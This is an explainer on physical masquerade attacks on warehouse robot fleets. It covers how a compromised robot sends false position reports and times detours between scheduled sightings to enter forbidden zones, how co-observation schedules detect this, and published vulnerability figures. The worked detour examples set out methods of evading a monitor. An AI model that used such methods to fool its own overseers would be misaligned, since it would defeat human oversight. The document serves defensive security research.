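# Physical masquerade attacks on multi-robot systems

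## What is a physical masquerade attack?

In a physical masquerade attack, an attacker takes over the software of one robot in a fleet of mobile robots and drives it to a place it must not enter, while the robot keeps reporting that it is on its assigned route. Kacper Wardega, Roberto Tron and Wenchao Li of Boston University named the attack in 2019, and researchers in robotics and computer security have since produced a small body of work on it.

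Suppose that robots in a warehouse carry shelves to packing stations, and that robot 12 has orders to take a shelf down aisle 4. Two aisles away, a worker has come to pick up a fallen box, so the control system has closed the area around the worker to all robots. Robot 12 reports positions in aisle 4 that match its planned route second by second. It has actually turned off at the first junction and is driving through the closed area, but nobody watching the control screen has any reason to press the stop button.

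Real fleets of this general kind are very large. Amazon's passed one million robots, as Wilkins (2026), in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*, reported in October. That count takes in arms and sorting machines, but most of the robots do move things around: Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) relays an interview in which Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, put the arms that can grasp goods or parcels at only a few thousand. One of the mobile models, Hercules, carries whole shelving units to workers, according to GeekWire, and Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots* describes a system, DeepFleet, that coordinates the robots' traffic. (None of this shows that Amazon's robots are open to the attack. The 2019 research mentions them as an example of where industry is heading, but its experiments ran on simulated robots.)

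### How a centrally planned fleet works

Much of the research assumes a fleet with a single planner in charge, the central controller. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *HOLA Robots*, describe the arrangement, which runs roughly like this:

1. Tasks arrive in a queue, such as "bring this shelf to that station".
2. The controller works out routes for all the robots together, so that they complete the tasks without colliding and without entering any area that is out of bounds.
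3. The controller sends the robots their routes, a stretch at a time. The part that it has revealed so far is the announcement.
4. The robots move, and each one sends back a message about where it is. This message is its self-report.
5. The controller compares each self-report with the position that the plan gives for that moment. A mismatch means that something has gone wrong.

Step 5, in which the controller compares each robot's self-reported position with the plan, is meant to catch breakdowns. If a robot stalls behind a fallen box, it reports a position short of the planned one, and the controller detects the mismatch. This works well as long as the report is true, but the report comes from the robot being checked, which could send a false one.

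In *Resilience of Multi-Robot Systems to Physical Masquerade Attacks* (2019), Wardega, Tron and Li assume that the attacker controls all the software on the compromised robot, including the software that communicates with the controller. The controller has already sent the robot its route, so the attacker only has to report the positions on that route, one at a time. These reports match the controller's plan even when the robot is elsewhere. When Wardega and colleagues simulated this attack in 2023, a controller that relied on self-reports alone missed essentially every trip into a forbidden location.

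The attacker can make a compromised robot report anything, but must still physically get it to the forbidden place. Taking over the software does not make the robot's motor faster, and in the 2019 model a compromised robot can move only as an uncompromised one can. To stay undetected, it must also avoid blocking the robots that still work properly. A blocked robot fails to make its next move, and its truthful self-report reveals the problem.

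### Multi-agent path finding

Step 2 in the list is a well-studied problem in its own right: multi-agent path finding, or MAPF. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, collected its standard definitions. Picture the floor as a grid of cells and time as a series of equal steps. In each step a robot either waits or moves to a neighbouring cell. A plan gives every robot a route from its start to its goal, and the plan is valid if no two routes conflict. Researchers differ on what to count as a conflict, but two bans are common. Two robots may not occupy the same cell at the same step, and two robots may not swap cells in a single step. (The 2019 attack paper's own definition includes only the ban on sharing a cell. The 2023 paper has both.)

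The ban on swapping can make a plan longer. For example, a corridor is one cell wide and four cells long, with a side bay next to the second cell. Robot A must get from cell 1 to cell 4, and robot B from cell 4 to cell 1. If swaps were allowed, both could finish in three steps by driving straight through each other in the middle. With swaps banned, A has to move to cell 2, pull into the bay while B passes, and then come out and continue to cell 4, which takes five steps. Planners usually try to minimize either the step at which the last robot arrives (the "makespan") or the sum of all the robots' travel times.

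The model leaves out many practical details. In its classical form, robots have no size or shape, and every move takes exactly one step. Some variants are more realistic. For example, the 2019 attack paper also considers rectangular robots on an open floor, each of which can cover only a limited distance per time step. The classical problem also ends once every robot has reached its goal, whereas a warehouse robot gets a new task after finishing one, so planning must continue.

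### Forbidden zones and co-observations

A forbidden zone is a place that robots must not enter. It may contain security-sensitive equipment or human workers (Yang and Tron, 2024, *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning*). Zones can also be temporary. In the 2023 model, the controller may close an area because a person is walking through it, conditions there are unsafe, or a nearby robot has lost track of its own position.

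A properly working robot stays out of a forbidden zone only because its route doesn't enter it. Under the 2019 definitions, the planner treats forbidden cells as obstacles, just like cells containing a pillar, so no valid route crosses them. An attacking robot that has stopped following its route still can't drive through a pillar, but it can drive into the forbidden cells because they are ordinary floor.

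Because a compromised robot's own reports cannot be trusted, the controller needs another source of information, and the other robots are the obvious choice. They already carry cameras or similar sensors, ordinarily to avoid collisions when something goes wrong. The Boston University researchers proposed that each robot should also report which other robots it can see, and where; each such sighting is called a co-observation. A robot sees whatever is in the neighbouring cells in the grid models, and everything within a fixed distance in the open-floor model.

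The controller has the whole plan, so it can compute in advance an observation schedule, which lists which robots should see each other, where and when. If the plan takes robot 7 past robot 12 in aisle 4 at step 20, robot 7 should report a sighting at that step. If robot 12 has left its planned path, that sighting will be missing. If robot 9 then sees robot 12 in a different aisle, the controller receives a sighting that isn't on the schedule. Either discrepancy is enough to raise the alarm, whatever robot 12 reports about itself. A fixed camera could provide sightings just as well. The check is weak between sightings, when no other robot is near enough to contradict robot 12's false reports.

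Defending against a physical masquerade attack differs from the patrolling problem in older robotics literature, where reliable robots do nothing but guard against an intruder from outside. In a physical masquerade attack, the intruder is one of the robots in the fleet, and the others have to guard against it while doing their usual work, such as carrying shelves. The controller doesn't know which robot is compromised, or whether any is, so any defence has to treat every robot as both a possible culprit and a possible witness.

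Detecting a physical masquerade attack more closely resembles fault detection, since a robot can be missing from its post because of an attacker or a flat battery, and a co-observation schedule would catch both. Wardega and colleagues therefore describe an attack that gets past the schedule as a kind of "unobservable fault". But unlike a broken robot, which stops in a random place, an attacker who knows the schedule can time the detour to fit between two sightings.

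### Two kinds of impersonation

In a physical masquerade attack, a robot appears to be working properly when it is not. The term can mislead because "masquerade" suggests a false identity, whereas the robot in this attack uses its own, so robot 12 sends its messages as robot 12. Some other attacks on robot fleets do use false identities. For example, a rogue device might send messages in robot 7's name, or one device might pretend to be many separate robots (a Sybil attack).

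The distinction matters because the usual remedy for false identities does not stop a physical masquerade attack. Suppose that every robot signs its messages with a secret key, so that no other device can send messages in its name. The signatures would stop a rogue device from posing as robot 12, but they would not stop a compromised robot 12 from sending false reports about its location, because the attacker controls the software that does the signing. If the robot falsely reported "I am in aisle 4", the controller would check the signature and find it genuine.

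Still, Wardega and colleagues say that defences against Sybil and spoofing attacks inspired their work. They point in particular to a method that uses the physics of wireless signals to protect a robot network from Sybil attackers. They took from it the general approach of checking a message against physical evidence, which is harder to forge. When a robot lies about its position, that evidence is the robot itself, which another robot can see.

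### Where the name comes from

In computer security, a masquerade attack is usually one in which an intruder uses a legitimate user's identity, for instance by logging in with a stolen password. The 2019 paper cites a 2008 survey of insider-attack detection by Malek Ben Salem, Shlomo Hershkop and Salvatore Stolfo for this older usage. In the physical version, a person hides behind a robot's status as a member of the fleet, much as a password thief hides behind an employee's status in a company. Wardega, Tron and Li added "physical" to distinguish their attack from the network kind. The distinction is useful because a password thief leaves traces only in computer records, while a compromised robot is always somewhere on the floor.

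*Masquerade Attack Detection Through Observation Planning for Multi-Robot Systems* (Wardega, Tron and Li, 2019), a short conference version of the work, uses "masquerade attack" in its title but "physical masquerade attacks" in its text, and gives the same explanation for the word "physical".

In *Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization Against Plan-Deviation Attacks using Co-Observations and Reachability Constraints* (2021), Yang and Tron used the newer term "plan-deviation attacks" and credited the 2019 paper with introducing them. The 2023 and 2024 papers kept this term. The project's web page, Boston University's *Modeling physical masquerade attacks*, still uses "physical masquerade attack" for the general idea of the disguised insider, and uses "deviation attack", which the group says it coined, for the manoeuvre.

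"Physical masquerade attack" and "plan-deviation attack" are close in meaning but not quite interchangeable. In the 2019 definition of a physical masquerade attack, the compromised robot is trying to enter an unauthorised place, and in 2021 "plan-deviation attack" meant the same thing. The 2023 paper uses "plan-deviation attack" for any deliberate departure from the route that the compromised robot hides with false self-reports, and "forbidden plan-deviation attack" for one that also aims for a forbidden zone. If a compromised robot leaves its route for an empty, permitted corner of the warehouse, sits there for ten steps and returns, all while hiding the detour, it has carried out a plan-deviation attack in the 2023 sense but not yet an attack by the 2019 definition.

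## How does a compromised robot leave its route unnoticed?

To go unnoticed, a compromised robot must send false positions and, which is harder, follow a path into the forbidden zone that changes nothing in the other robots' reports. In 2019, Wardega and colleagues formulated the search for such a path as a route-planning problem called Attack-MAPF. Ordinary multi-agent path finding (MAPF) produces routes for the whole fleet. In Attack-MAPF, those routes are given, and the goal is to find a different route for one robot.

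### The Attack-MAPF definition

Let xⱼ(t) be the cell that the plan assigns to robot j at step t, in a plan of T steps. The attacker controls one robot, a, and looks for a path y, where y(t) is the cell that robot a really occupies at step t. W is the map. U is the set of available moves (on a grid, waiting or going one cell up, down, left or right), and δ gives the cell to which each move leads. Ω contains every cell that the planner treats as an obstacle. Part of it, Ξ, is the forbidden zone, and the rest of Ω is pillars and walls. The path y is a successful attack if it meets all of these conditions:

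| Condition | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | y(1) = xₐ(1) | The robot begins where the plan has it begin. |
| Map | y(t) ∈ W for every t | It stays on the map. |
| Movement | for every t < T there is a u ∈ U with δ(y(t), u) = y(t+1) | Every step is a move that the robot could ordinarily make. |
| Target | y(t) ∈ Ξ for at least one t | It enters a forbidden cell. |
| Obstacles | y(t) ∉ Ω \ Ξ for every t | It doesn't drive into pillars or walls. |
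| Collisions | y(t) ≠ xⱼ(t) for every t and every j ≠ a | It is never in a cell where another robot is due at that step. |
| Sightings | φ(xⱼ(t), xₐ(t)) ⇔ φ(xⱼ(t), y(t)) for every t and every j ≠ a | Every other robot sees it at exactly the steps when the plan has them seeing it. |

If such a path exists for any robot in the fleet, the plan is vulnerable. This version assumes a grid in which a robot fills one cell. The paper uses sets of locations instead of single cells, so the same conditions also cover robots with physical dimensions.

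The φ in the sightings condition is the observation function. φ(p, q) is true if a robot at p would see a robot at q, and false otherwise. In the 2019 grid experiments it is true when the two cells are adjacent, so whenever robot 7 sees robot 12, robot 12 also sees robot 7. The definition doesn't require this symmetry. For example, a robot with only a forward-facing camera could see a robot ahead that doesn't see it. Each robot can also have its own φ, which allows for a mix of mobile robots and fixed cameras.

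The double arrow in the sightings condition means that its two sides must be both true or both false, so the attacker can neither avoid a scheduled sighting by another robot nor cause an unscheduled one. The condition covers only what the other robots see of robot a. It doesn't restrict what robot a itself sees, because the attacker knows the whole plan in this version of the problem and can report robot a's scheduled sightings as if they had happened.

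The 2019 definition doesn't ban swaps, so in the model the attacker could drive through a healthy robot coming the other way. With adjacent-cell vision, the sightings condition rules out most such cases, because the two robots would be adjacent before and after the swap and the plan would have to include a sighting at both steps.

### A detour on a grid

Suppose robot 12 is compromised. Robot 7 sees it at (1,1), meaning column 1 and row 1, at step 2. Robot 9 is due to see it at (5,1) at step 8. The forbidden cell is (3,2), directly above the middle of the route. The trip from (1,1) to (5,1) takes four moves and the robot has six steps, so the plan has it wait for two steps at (3,1).

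| Step | Assigned cell | Actual cell | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | (1,1) | (1,1) | Robot 7 |
| 3 | (2,1) | (2,1) | nobody |
| 4 | (3,1) | (3,1) | nobody |
| 5 | (3,1) | (3,2), forbidden | nobody |
| 6 | (3,1) | (3,1) | nobody |
| 7 | (4,1) | (4,1) | nobody |
| 8 | (5,1) | (5,1) | Robot 9 |

Robot 12 takes three moves to get from (1,1) to the forbidden cell and three more to reach (5,1). The six moves take six steps, so it arrives in front of robot 9 on time. It is off its route for only one step, during which it reports that it is waiting at (3,1).

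The example assumes that nobody sees the detour. If a healthy robot were at (2,2), (4,2) or (3,3) at step 5, it would be adjacent to the forbidden cell and would report robot 12 there. An attacker who knows the plan can check beforehand whether a robot will be in one of those positions. A cautious defender doesn't rely on such a sighting. In *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning, Reachability Analysis*, Yang and Tron (2024) call a plan secure only if any trip into a forbidden region makes the robot miss its next scheduled sighting.

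Suppose another robot is also due to see robot 12 at (3,1) at step 5. Robot 12's assigned route doesn't have to change, since it is already supposed to be waiting there. To visit (3,2) before this sighting, the attacker must get there and back to (3,1) between steps 2 and 5, which takes 3 + 1 = 4 moves when only three steps are available. If it waits until after the sighting, going from (3,1) to (3,2) and then to (5,1) takes 1 + 3 = 4 moves, again with only three steps available. Either way, robot 12 arrives one step late and another robot reports it missing.

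Boston University's project page illustrates the same remedy with two robots. If both take the shortest routes, one can enter the sensitive area unnoticed. The planner prevents this by also requiring the robots to see each other in the middle of their paths.

### The attack needs spare time

The arithmetic generalises. Suppose that witnesses are due to see a robot at p₁ at step t₁ and next at p₂ at step t₂, and write d for the number of moves on the shortest path between two cells. The robot can visit a forbidden cell c in between and still be on time only if

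d(p₁, c) + d(c, p₂) ≤ t₂ − t₁.

The robot's spare time is t₂ − t₁ − d(p₁, p₂), the number of steps left over if it takes the shortest path. In the first version of the example, it has two spare steps, and the detour takes two extra moves.

Robot 12 still has two spare steps with the new sighting at step 5, but one now falls before the sighting and one after, and the attacker can't carry the first one over. On a grid with only four directions of movement, a single spare step isn't enough for a detour. Any two paths between the same pair of cells differ in length by an even number of moves, so a detour adds at least two.

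On a grid, a robot doesn't always need spare time to leave its route unnoticed. Suppose witnesses see a robot at (1,1) at step 2 and at (3,3) at step 6. It needs all four steps to make the trip, but it can take any of six shortest paths. If its orders are to go along the bottom row and then up column 3, it could go through (2,2) instead and still arrive on time. The inequality covers this case because two moves to (2,2) and two moves from it fit within the four available steps (2 + 2 ≤ 4). On an open floor without obstacles, the only shortest path is a straight line, so any real detour requires extra time or speed. Yang and Tron used the corresponding inequality for that setting in 2021, with top speed multiplied by the available time on the right-hand side.

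Meeting the inequality doesn't guarantee a successful attack, since other robots may be in the way or within sight. But an attacker or defender can use it to decide where to look. In their 2019 open-floor experiments, Wardega and colleagues listed the periods when a given robot would be unobserved, then tried to fit a trip to each forbidden location into each period.

Simulations support the link between long gaps and successful attacks. In 2023, Wardega and colleagues ran fleets of 10 to 100 robots on 32 × 32 grids with about 200 obstacles, and sorted the runs by the longest time that the compromised robot went between sightings. The attackers in these runs were bold, meaning that they would deviate even at some risk of detection. When the longest gap was under 15 steps, fewer than 10% of them made it into the forbidden cell. At 40 steps, about 70% did. (These figures count every trip into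 the forbidden cell, including those that the controller noticed.)

The verification algorithm was also used to check for stealthy attackers, who deviate from their route only if they are certain to enter an off-limits area undetected. It could rule out such an attack in every scenario where robots were seen at least every 10 steps, but in only 81% of scenarios for the robots with the longest gaps between sightings.

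Whether a compromised robot can reach a forbidden cell unnoticed depends on how long the gap between sightings is relative to the distance it must travel, so "a sighting every 10 steps" is not a safety standard. In ten steps, a robot can move at most five cells away and return to the same place. The experiment picked its forbidden cells at random on a fairly large grid, so most were probably out of reach. In the worked example, the gap is only six steps, but the attack succeeds because the assigned route runs right beside the forbidden cell.

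### Being seen in the wrong place

In the example, "due to be seen at (5,1)" meant that the robot had to be seen in that exact cell. The 2019 formula doesn't require this. Its observation function returns only true or false, so the sightings condition checks whether robot 9 saw robot 12 at step 8, but not where robot 12 was. This seems looser than intended, since the paper describes robots that others must see "at specific locations and at specific times".

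The 2023 definitions record the place as well. They start from a deviation by robot a on timesteps (s, f), which is a set of movements that differs from the plan only in the position of robot a, and only at the steps strictly between s and f. In the notation used above,

y(t) ≠ xₐ(t) exactly when s < t < f, while every other robot j is at xⱼ(t) throughout.

The detour in the table is a deviation on (4, 6). If the controller has only self-reports, a deviation goes undetected as long as robot a does not collide with or block another robot, because every healthy robot then reports what it would have reported anyway.

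Once robots report sightings too, the report of robot i at step t has two parts. One is whether its own move succeeded. The other is an entry (i, j, cell) for each robot j that it can see, giving the cell where it sees it. Write βᵢ(t) for the report that the plan implies and β̃ᵢ(t) for the one that robot i actually sends. The deviation then goes undetected if

β̃ᵢ(t) = βᵢ(t) for every step t and every robot i other than a.

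Robot a's own reports don't appear in this condition because the attacker writes them. In the short version of the 2023 paper, Wardega and colleagues explain the rule in words. The controller detects a problem if a robot fails to carry out an action, misses a robot it should have seen, or sees one it shouldn't have. That list doesn't clearly cover seeing the right robot at the right time but in the wrong cell, although this does change the entry in the formula.

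To see the difference, go back to the version of the example with the extra sighting at step 5. Robot 9 is driving down column 5. It is at (5,3) at step 7 and at (5,2) at step 8, when it is due to see robot 12 directly below it, at (5,1). The plan ends there, and no other robot is nearby after step 5. The attacker does the following:

1. At step 5, robot 12 is at (3,1), as planned, and the witness sees it.
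2. At step 6, it enters the forbidden cell (3,2).
3. At step 7, it moves on to (4,2). Robot 9 is diagonally opposite, at (5,3), and robots see only adjacent cells, so there is no sighting. The plan doesn't have one at this step either.
4. At step 8, robot 12 waits at (4,2). Robot 9 arrives at (5,2), right next to it, and sees it.

Robot 9 was due to see robot 12 at step 8 and did, so this path meets every condition of Attack-MAPF. The path fails under the 2023 definition because the plan implies the entry (9, 12, (5,1)), but robot 9 sends (9, 12, (4,2)).

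With the true-or-false version, a robot can even stand in the forbidden cell while another robot sees it. For example, a robot at (4,2) may be due to see robot 12 below it at (4,1), but robot 12 is beside it at (3,2) instead. The answer to "did you see robot 12?" is still yes.

Any deviation that gets past the 2023 check also meets the 2019 conditions, so a plan with no attack under the 2019 conditions is also safe against a single attacker under the stricter check. But some of the plans that the 2019 experiments counted as vulnerable may be vulnerable only to attacks that a controller would catch by comparing cells. Recording the cell should take little extra work, since a robot that can recognise robot 12 in a neighbouring cell can presumably tell which cell robot 12 is in.

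### When the robot need not come back

Attack-MAPF does not require the attacker to reach a goal. In their short 2019 conference paper, Wardega and colleagues list the rules for ordinary robots and for the attacker side by side, and leave the attacker's "goal" entry blank. A compromised robot needs to return to its route only because it is due to be seen there.

After the last scheduled sighting, half of the inequality drops out. The attacker needs only d(p₁, c) ≤ T − t₁, enough time to reach the forbidden cell before the plan ends. If robot 9 were not due to see robot 12 at step 8, and no other robot were due to see it after step 2, robot 12 could enter (3,2) at step 5 and stay there. It could also reach a forbidden cell six moves away, whereas it could go no further than three if it had to return to where it started by step 8. The 2019 paper illustrates this timing with six robots on an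 open floor. One robot passes another as scheduled, then goes to the secure location without any unplanned sighting.

The 2023 definition does not always require the robot to return. It looks stricter because a deviation on (s, f) has the robot back in its assigned position at step f, but the definition allows f to fall after the end of the plan, in which case the robot never has to return.

In a real warehouse, somebody would eventually notice that the shelf hadn't arrived. The models leave this out, although it would be easy to include. A packing station that registers each robot's arrival, by some means the robot can't fake, adds another scheduled sighting at the end of the route. Yang and Tron similarly say that planned stops can also be interpreted as fixed, trusted cameras. With an arrival check, an attacker has to either make the round trip or accept that the robot's absence will set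 off the alarm.

### Why the attacker keeps out of the way

To go unnoticed, the compromised robot must also leave the healthy robots able to carry on as planned, since a blocked robot will truthfully report a failed move. Suppose robot 12 is in cell (4,2) at a step when robot 9 is due to move there. At first robot 9 looks like the faulty one, because it isn't where it should be. But if the robots report sightings, robot 9 will also report seeing robot 12 in (4,2), where robot 12 isn't supposed to be.

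An attacker can avoid a crash by staying out of the cells that other robots occupy, but to go undetected it must also leave free every cell they are about to enter. The collision condition therefore compares the attacker's path with the cells that the plan assigns to the other robots.

The 2023 experiments give some idea of how often attackers make such mistakes. In one set of runs, Wardega and colleagues gave the controller no sightings, so it could detect a bold attacker only if the compromised robot hit a healthy one or occupied a cell where a healthy one was meant to be. The controller caught about 20% of the trips into the forbidden cell when the attackers knew only the next step of the plan, and about 6% when they knew more than 25 steps ahead and so could see where the other robots were going.

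## Why do ordinary route planners leave room for the attack?

Ordinary route planners search for quick, collision-free routes without accounting for which robots see each other. A plan can be excellent by that standard even if one of its robots goes unseen for most of the trip.

### What planners minimise and what they check

*Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding* (Sharon, Stern and colleagues, 2015) mentions three quantities that a planner can minimise: total travel time, finishing time and "fuel", which counts moves but not waits. The first two remain in use, for example in *A General Framework for Dynamic MAPF using Multi-Shot ASP and Tunnels* (2025), which defines both. Apart from minimising such a quantity, a standard planner checks only for collisions.

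Suppose robot 12 has to go from (1,1) to (3,3) while robot 7 stands at (4,1), and robots see only adjacent cells. Robot 12 has six shortest paths, each four moves long and free of collisions. Robot 7 would see it on only one of them, the path that runs along the bottom row to (3,1). The planner ranks all six equally, so whether robot 7 sees robot 12 may depend on an arbitrary detail, such as the order in which the program tries the four directions.

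In other cases a sighting adds travel time, so a planner that minimises travel time will rule it out. Say robot 12 drives along row 1 from (1,1) to (5,1), and robot 7 drives the other way along row 3, from (6,3) to (2,3). They are never adjacent, and their trips take 8 steps in total. For one to see the other, at least one has to leave its row and come back, which brings the total to 10. Yang and Tron found the same trade-off in their 2024 simulations of robots mapping an area. Once they added the security requirements, including scheduled sightings, no robot explored the top left corner of the map.

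The usual planning objectives also leave robots with spare time that an attacker can use. Suppose robot 12 needs 4 steps to reach its goal and the slowest robot in the fleet needs 20. If the planner minimises only the finishing time, robot 12 can take 16 extra steps without delaying the fleet. If it minimises total travel time, robot 12 arrives promptly, but in the standard problem it then stays at its goal until the others finish. If no other robot is due to observe it there, a compromised robot 12 can use those 16 steps to visit a forbidden cell up to eight moves away and return.

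### Conflict-based search

Sharon and colleagues' method, conflict-based search (CBS), finds the plan with the lowest total travel time. It works like this:

1. Find the shortest path for each robot on its own, ignoring the others.
2. Check the paths for collisions. If there are none, the plan is finished.
3. If two robots collide, make two copies of the plan. In one copy, ban the first robot from that cell at that step. In the other, ban the second robot.
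4. In each copy, find a new shortest path for the banned robot and work out the new total cost.
5. Take the cheapest unfinished copy and go back to step 2.

At most one of the two robots can be in the disputed cell at that step, so every valid plan obeys at least one of the two bans, and splitting the plan never rules out a solution. Because the search always continues with the shortest copy, the first collision-free plan it finds is also the shortest possible.

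Sharon and colleagues give an example with two agents, drawn as mice, that each have a three-step route to cheese. The initial plan totals 6 steps, but both mice reach cell D after two steps and collide. Banning either mouse from D at that time makes it wait for one step. Both revised plans therefore total 7 steps, counting the wait, and the search returns the first of them.

In the finished plan, one mouse is next to D while the other is in it. Robots that could see into adjacent cells would see each other at that point, but only as a by-product of avoiding the collision, since CBS doesn't plan for sightings. If two robots' shortest paths never come near each other, CBS has no reason to change them, so the robots don't see each other.

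CBS can be slow because the number of copies may grow exponentially. *Suboptimal Variants of the Conflict-Based Search Algorithm for the Multi-Agent Pathfinding Problem* (Barer, Sharon and colleagues, 2014) introduced a faster variant, Enhanced CBS (ECBS). The user decides how far the total cost may exceed the minimum, for example by 30%. Within that limit, ECBS can give a robot a somewhat longer path that collides with fewer of the other robots' current paths. It can also choose to work next on a copy of the plan with few collisions instead of the one with the lowest cost. On a large video-game map, CBS could handle up to 50 agents, while ECBS solved more than half of the problems with 200 agents, at a cost no more than 1% above the minimum.

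ECBS counts only actual collisions, so it treats passing another robot in the next cell the same as passing it ten cells away. But a robot that detours around a busy junction also avoids the robots that would have seen it there. ECBS may therefore produce fewer sightings than CBS, though the 2019 attack experiments didn't compare the two.

### How often are ordinary plans open to attack?

In 2019, Wardega and colleagues planned routes by conventional methods, then searched each plan for a way to get one robot into a forbidden zone undetected. They started with 100 random 8 × 8 grids without obstacles for each fleet size. They used Z3, a general-purpose solver that either finds a solution to a set of logical conditions or proves that there is none, to find both the routes and the attacks. A valid plan had to get the robots to their goals by a deadline, but could include extra moves or waiting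 before then without penalty.

| Robots on an 8 × 8 grid | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans open to attack | 92% | 97% | 98% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 91% | 96% | 89% |

The experiments on larger grids with obstacles used ECBS to plan the routes. They covered 50 grids per setting, with time limits of 20 minutes for planning and 20 minutes for the attack search. The open-floor experiments used 20 randomly generated cases per setting and a planner that minimised the total distance driven.

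| Map | Robots | Obstacles | Plans open to attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 × 10 grid | 4 | 10 | 96% |
| 20 × 20 grid | 5 | 20 | 94% |
| 40 × 40 grid | 3 | 50 | 94% |
| 40 × 40 grid | 6 | 50 | 100% |
| 80 × 80 grid | 7 | 100 | 100% |
| Open floor | 2 | 2 | 19 of 20 |
| Open floor | 3 | 2 | 19 of 20 |
| Open floor | 3 | 4 | 19 of 20 |
| Open floor | 4 | 4 | 20 of 20 |
| Open floor | 4 | 8 | 20 of 20 |
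| Open floor | 6 | 8 | 20 of 20 |

These rates are very high, but a plan counts as vulnerable if even one robot in the fleet could carry out the attack, so they don't mean that nine out of ten compromised robots would succeed. The attacker also knows the whole plan.

The healthy robots also see very little, only the four adjacent cells on the grids. In the 80 × 80 test, six healthy robots could watch at most 24 of the 6,400 cells at a time, so it would be surprising if such a plan were secure. The 8 × 8 results with 11 robots are more telling, because 89% of the plans were still open to attack even though the ten healthy robots could watch up to 40 of the 64 cells.

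Some of the grid attacks may depend on the loophole in the 2019 sightings condition, which checks whether a robot was seen but not where. The open-floor attacks shouldn't depend on it, because the search considered only periods when no other robot was due to see the compromised one. The success rate was just as high on the open floor, which suggests that the loophole isn't the main reason for the grid results.

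The open-floor attackers had plenty of time, though. The floor measured 10 by 10 units, and a robot could drive 0.2 units per step for about 100 steps, or 20 units in all. The longest straight route, the diagonal, is only about 14 units. Unless obstacles forced a long detour, every robot had at least 29 steps to spare, and the planner's objective did not penalize waiting.

### What longer-range sensing would change

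Wardega and colleagues tested only one sensing range on each kind of map: adjacent cells on the grids and 1.5 units on the open floor. A longer range would matter most on small maps. If robots could see everything within five moves, one robot near the middle of an empty 8 × 8 grid would see 50 of the other 63 cells. On the 80 × 80 grid, six robots with that range would see at most 360 cells, under 6% of the grid. In a real warehouse, shelves would also block part of the view.

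Letting robots see further helps only if the controller also compares cells, as in the 2023 rule. Under that rule, if every robot could see the whole floor, another robot's report would expose a compromised robot whenever it left its route. Under the 2019 condition, the compromised robot could drive into the forbidden zone in full view of the fleet without causing a mismatch.

### Why crowded fleets are safer

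In the 2023 experiments, Wardega and colleagues planned routes with ECBS, which kept the plans within 30% of optimal, and did not try to arrange sightings. The gaps between sightings were therefore the ones an ordinary planner happens to leave. Bold attackers succeeded less than 10% of the time when the longest gap was under 15 steps, but about 70% of the time when it was 40. The plans lasted 49 steps on average, so a robot with a 40-step gap could go unseen for most of its trip.

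These rates aren't comparable with the 2019 ones. In each 2023 run, one randomly chosen robot tried to reach one randomly chosen cell, whereas in 2019 an attack by any robot in the fleet was enough.

Gaps tend to be shorter in a crowd because more robots are watching. The 2023 grids had about 824 free cells. In a fleet of 10, the nine healthy robots could watch at most 36 of them at a time, or about 4%. In a fleet of 100, the 99 healthy robots could watch up to 396, nearly half. Robots in a crowd also have more collisions to avoid, and avoiding one often leaves two robots side by side, as in the example with the mice. Wardega and colleagues noticed in 2019 that congested plans with near-collisions were more secure.

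The 2023 verification results also support this. When the robots knew many steps of the plan in advance, the algorithm could rule out a guaranteed undetected attack in only about 70% of the scenarios with 10 robots. With more than 70 robots, the figure never fell below 95%.

However, these figures are for one random robot, and a larger fleet gives an attacker more robots to choose from. As a rough illustration, suppose each robot in a fleet of 10 independently had a 30% chance of being able to carry out an attack. The chance that at least one of them could is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. With 70 robots and a 5% chance each, it is 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, also about 97%. (Real robots' chances aren't independent, and failing to rule out an attack isn't the same as finding one.) Something similar may explain why the 8 × 8 results hardly improved between 3 robots and 11. Crowding makes an attack harder for someone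 who controls a random robot, but it may not do much against someone who can study the plan and pick which robot to compromise.

### Would newer planners do better?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests with planners from 2025 or 2026. Recent work on the attack has focused on defences. For example, *Distributed Online Task Assignment via Inexact ADMM for unplanned online tasks* (Yang and Tron, 2025) examines how a fleet can take on unexpected tasks without breaking its schedule of sightings.

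A faster planner is unlikely to close the gaps by itself. *EECBS* (Li, Ruml and Koenig, 2020) is considerably faster than ECBS, partly because it learns during the search to estimate the total travel time of an unfinished plan once completed. But it still looks for plans with a low total travel time and checks only for robots that share a cell or swap cells. Its speed could help indirectly if it let an operator run more robots on the same floor, since the robots would then pass each other more often.

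## What can a disguised robot do to the movement of the others?

A compromised robot can also do harm by obstructing other robots. If it stops at a busy junction or reports a slightly false position, it can delay much of the fleet or even cause a collision. Crowding makes it harder for the robot to enter a forbidden zone undetected, but probably makes obstruction easier, because more routes cross and more robots have to wait for each other.

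The 2019 attack goes unnoticed only if the compromised robot keeps out of the other robots' way. An attacker who wants to disrupt the fleet uses the robot to obstruct them instead. Anyone can see the resulting queue of robots and late deliveries, but not that somebody caused them on purpose.

A disguised robot's delays are believable because real robots are often late. *BTPG-max* (2025), a paper on carrying out multi-robot plans despite delays, gives slipping wheels as one cause. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues, 2025) adds mechanical problems, errors in a robot's estimate of its own position, and people in the way.

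Suppose robot 12 stops at a junction and truthfully reports that it is there. The controller will notice that it is behind schedule, as it would with any breakdown. Co-observations will confirm its reported position, since a passing robot 7 will see it there. Only the reason for stopping is false, and neither check covers that.

### How a one-step stall can ruin a schedule

Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding*, study what happens to a finished plan when a robot unexpectedly pauses. Their smallest example has two robots and a two-step plan. Robot A's goal is a cell in the middle of the map. Robot B has to pass through that cell to reach its goal on the far side. The plan sends B through first, but then B stalls for one step.

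| After step | A, as planned | B, as planned | A, if B stalls | B, if B stalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Next to the middle cell | Middle cell | Next to the middle cell | Still at its start |
| 2 | Middle cell (A's goal) | Far side (B's goal) | Middle cell, where it stays | Still at its start, now blocked |

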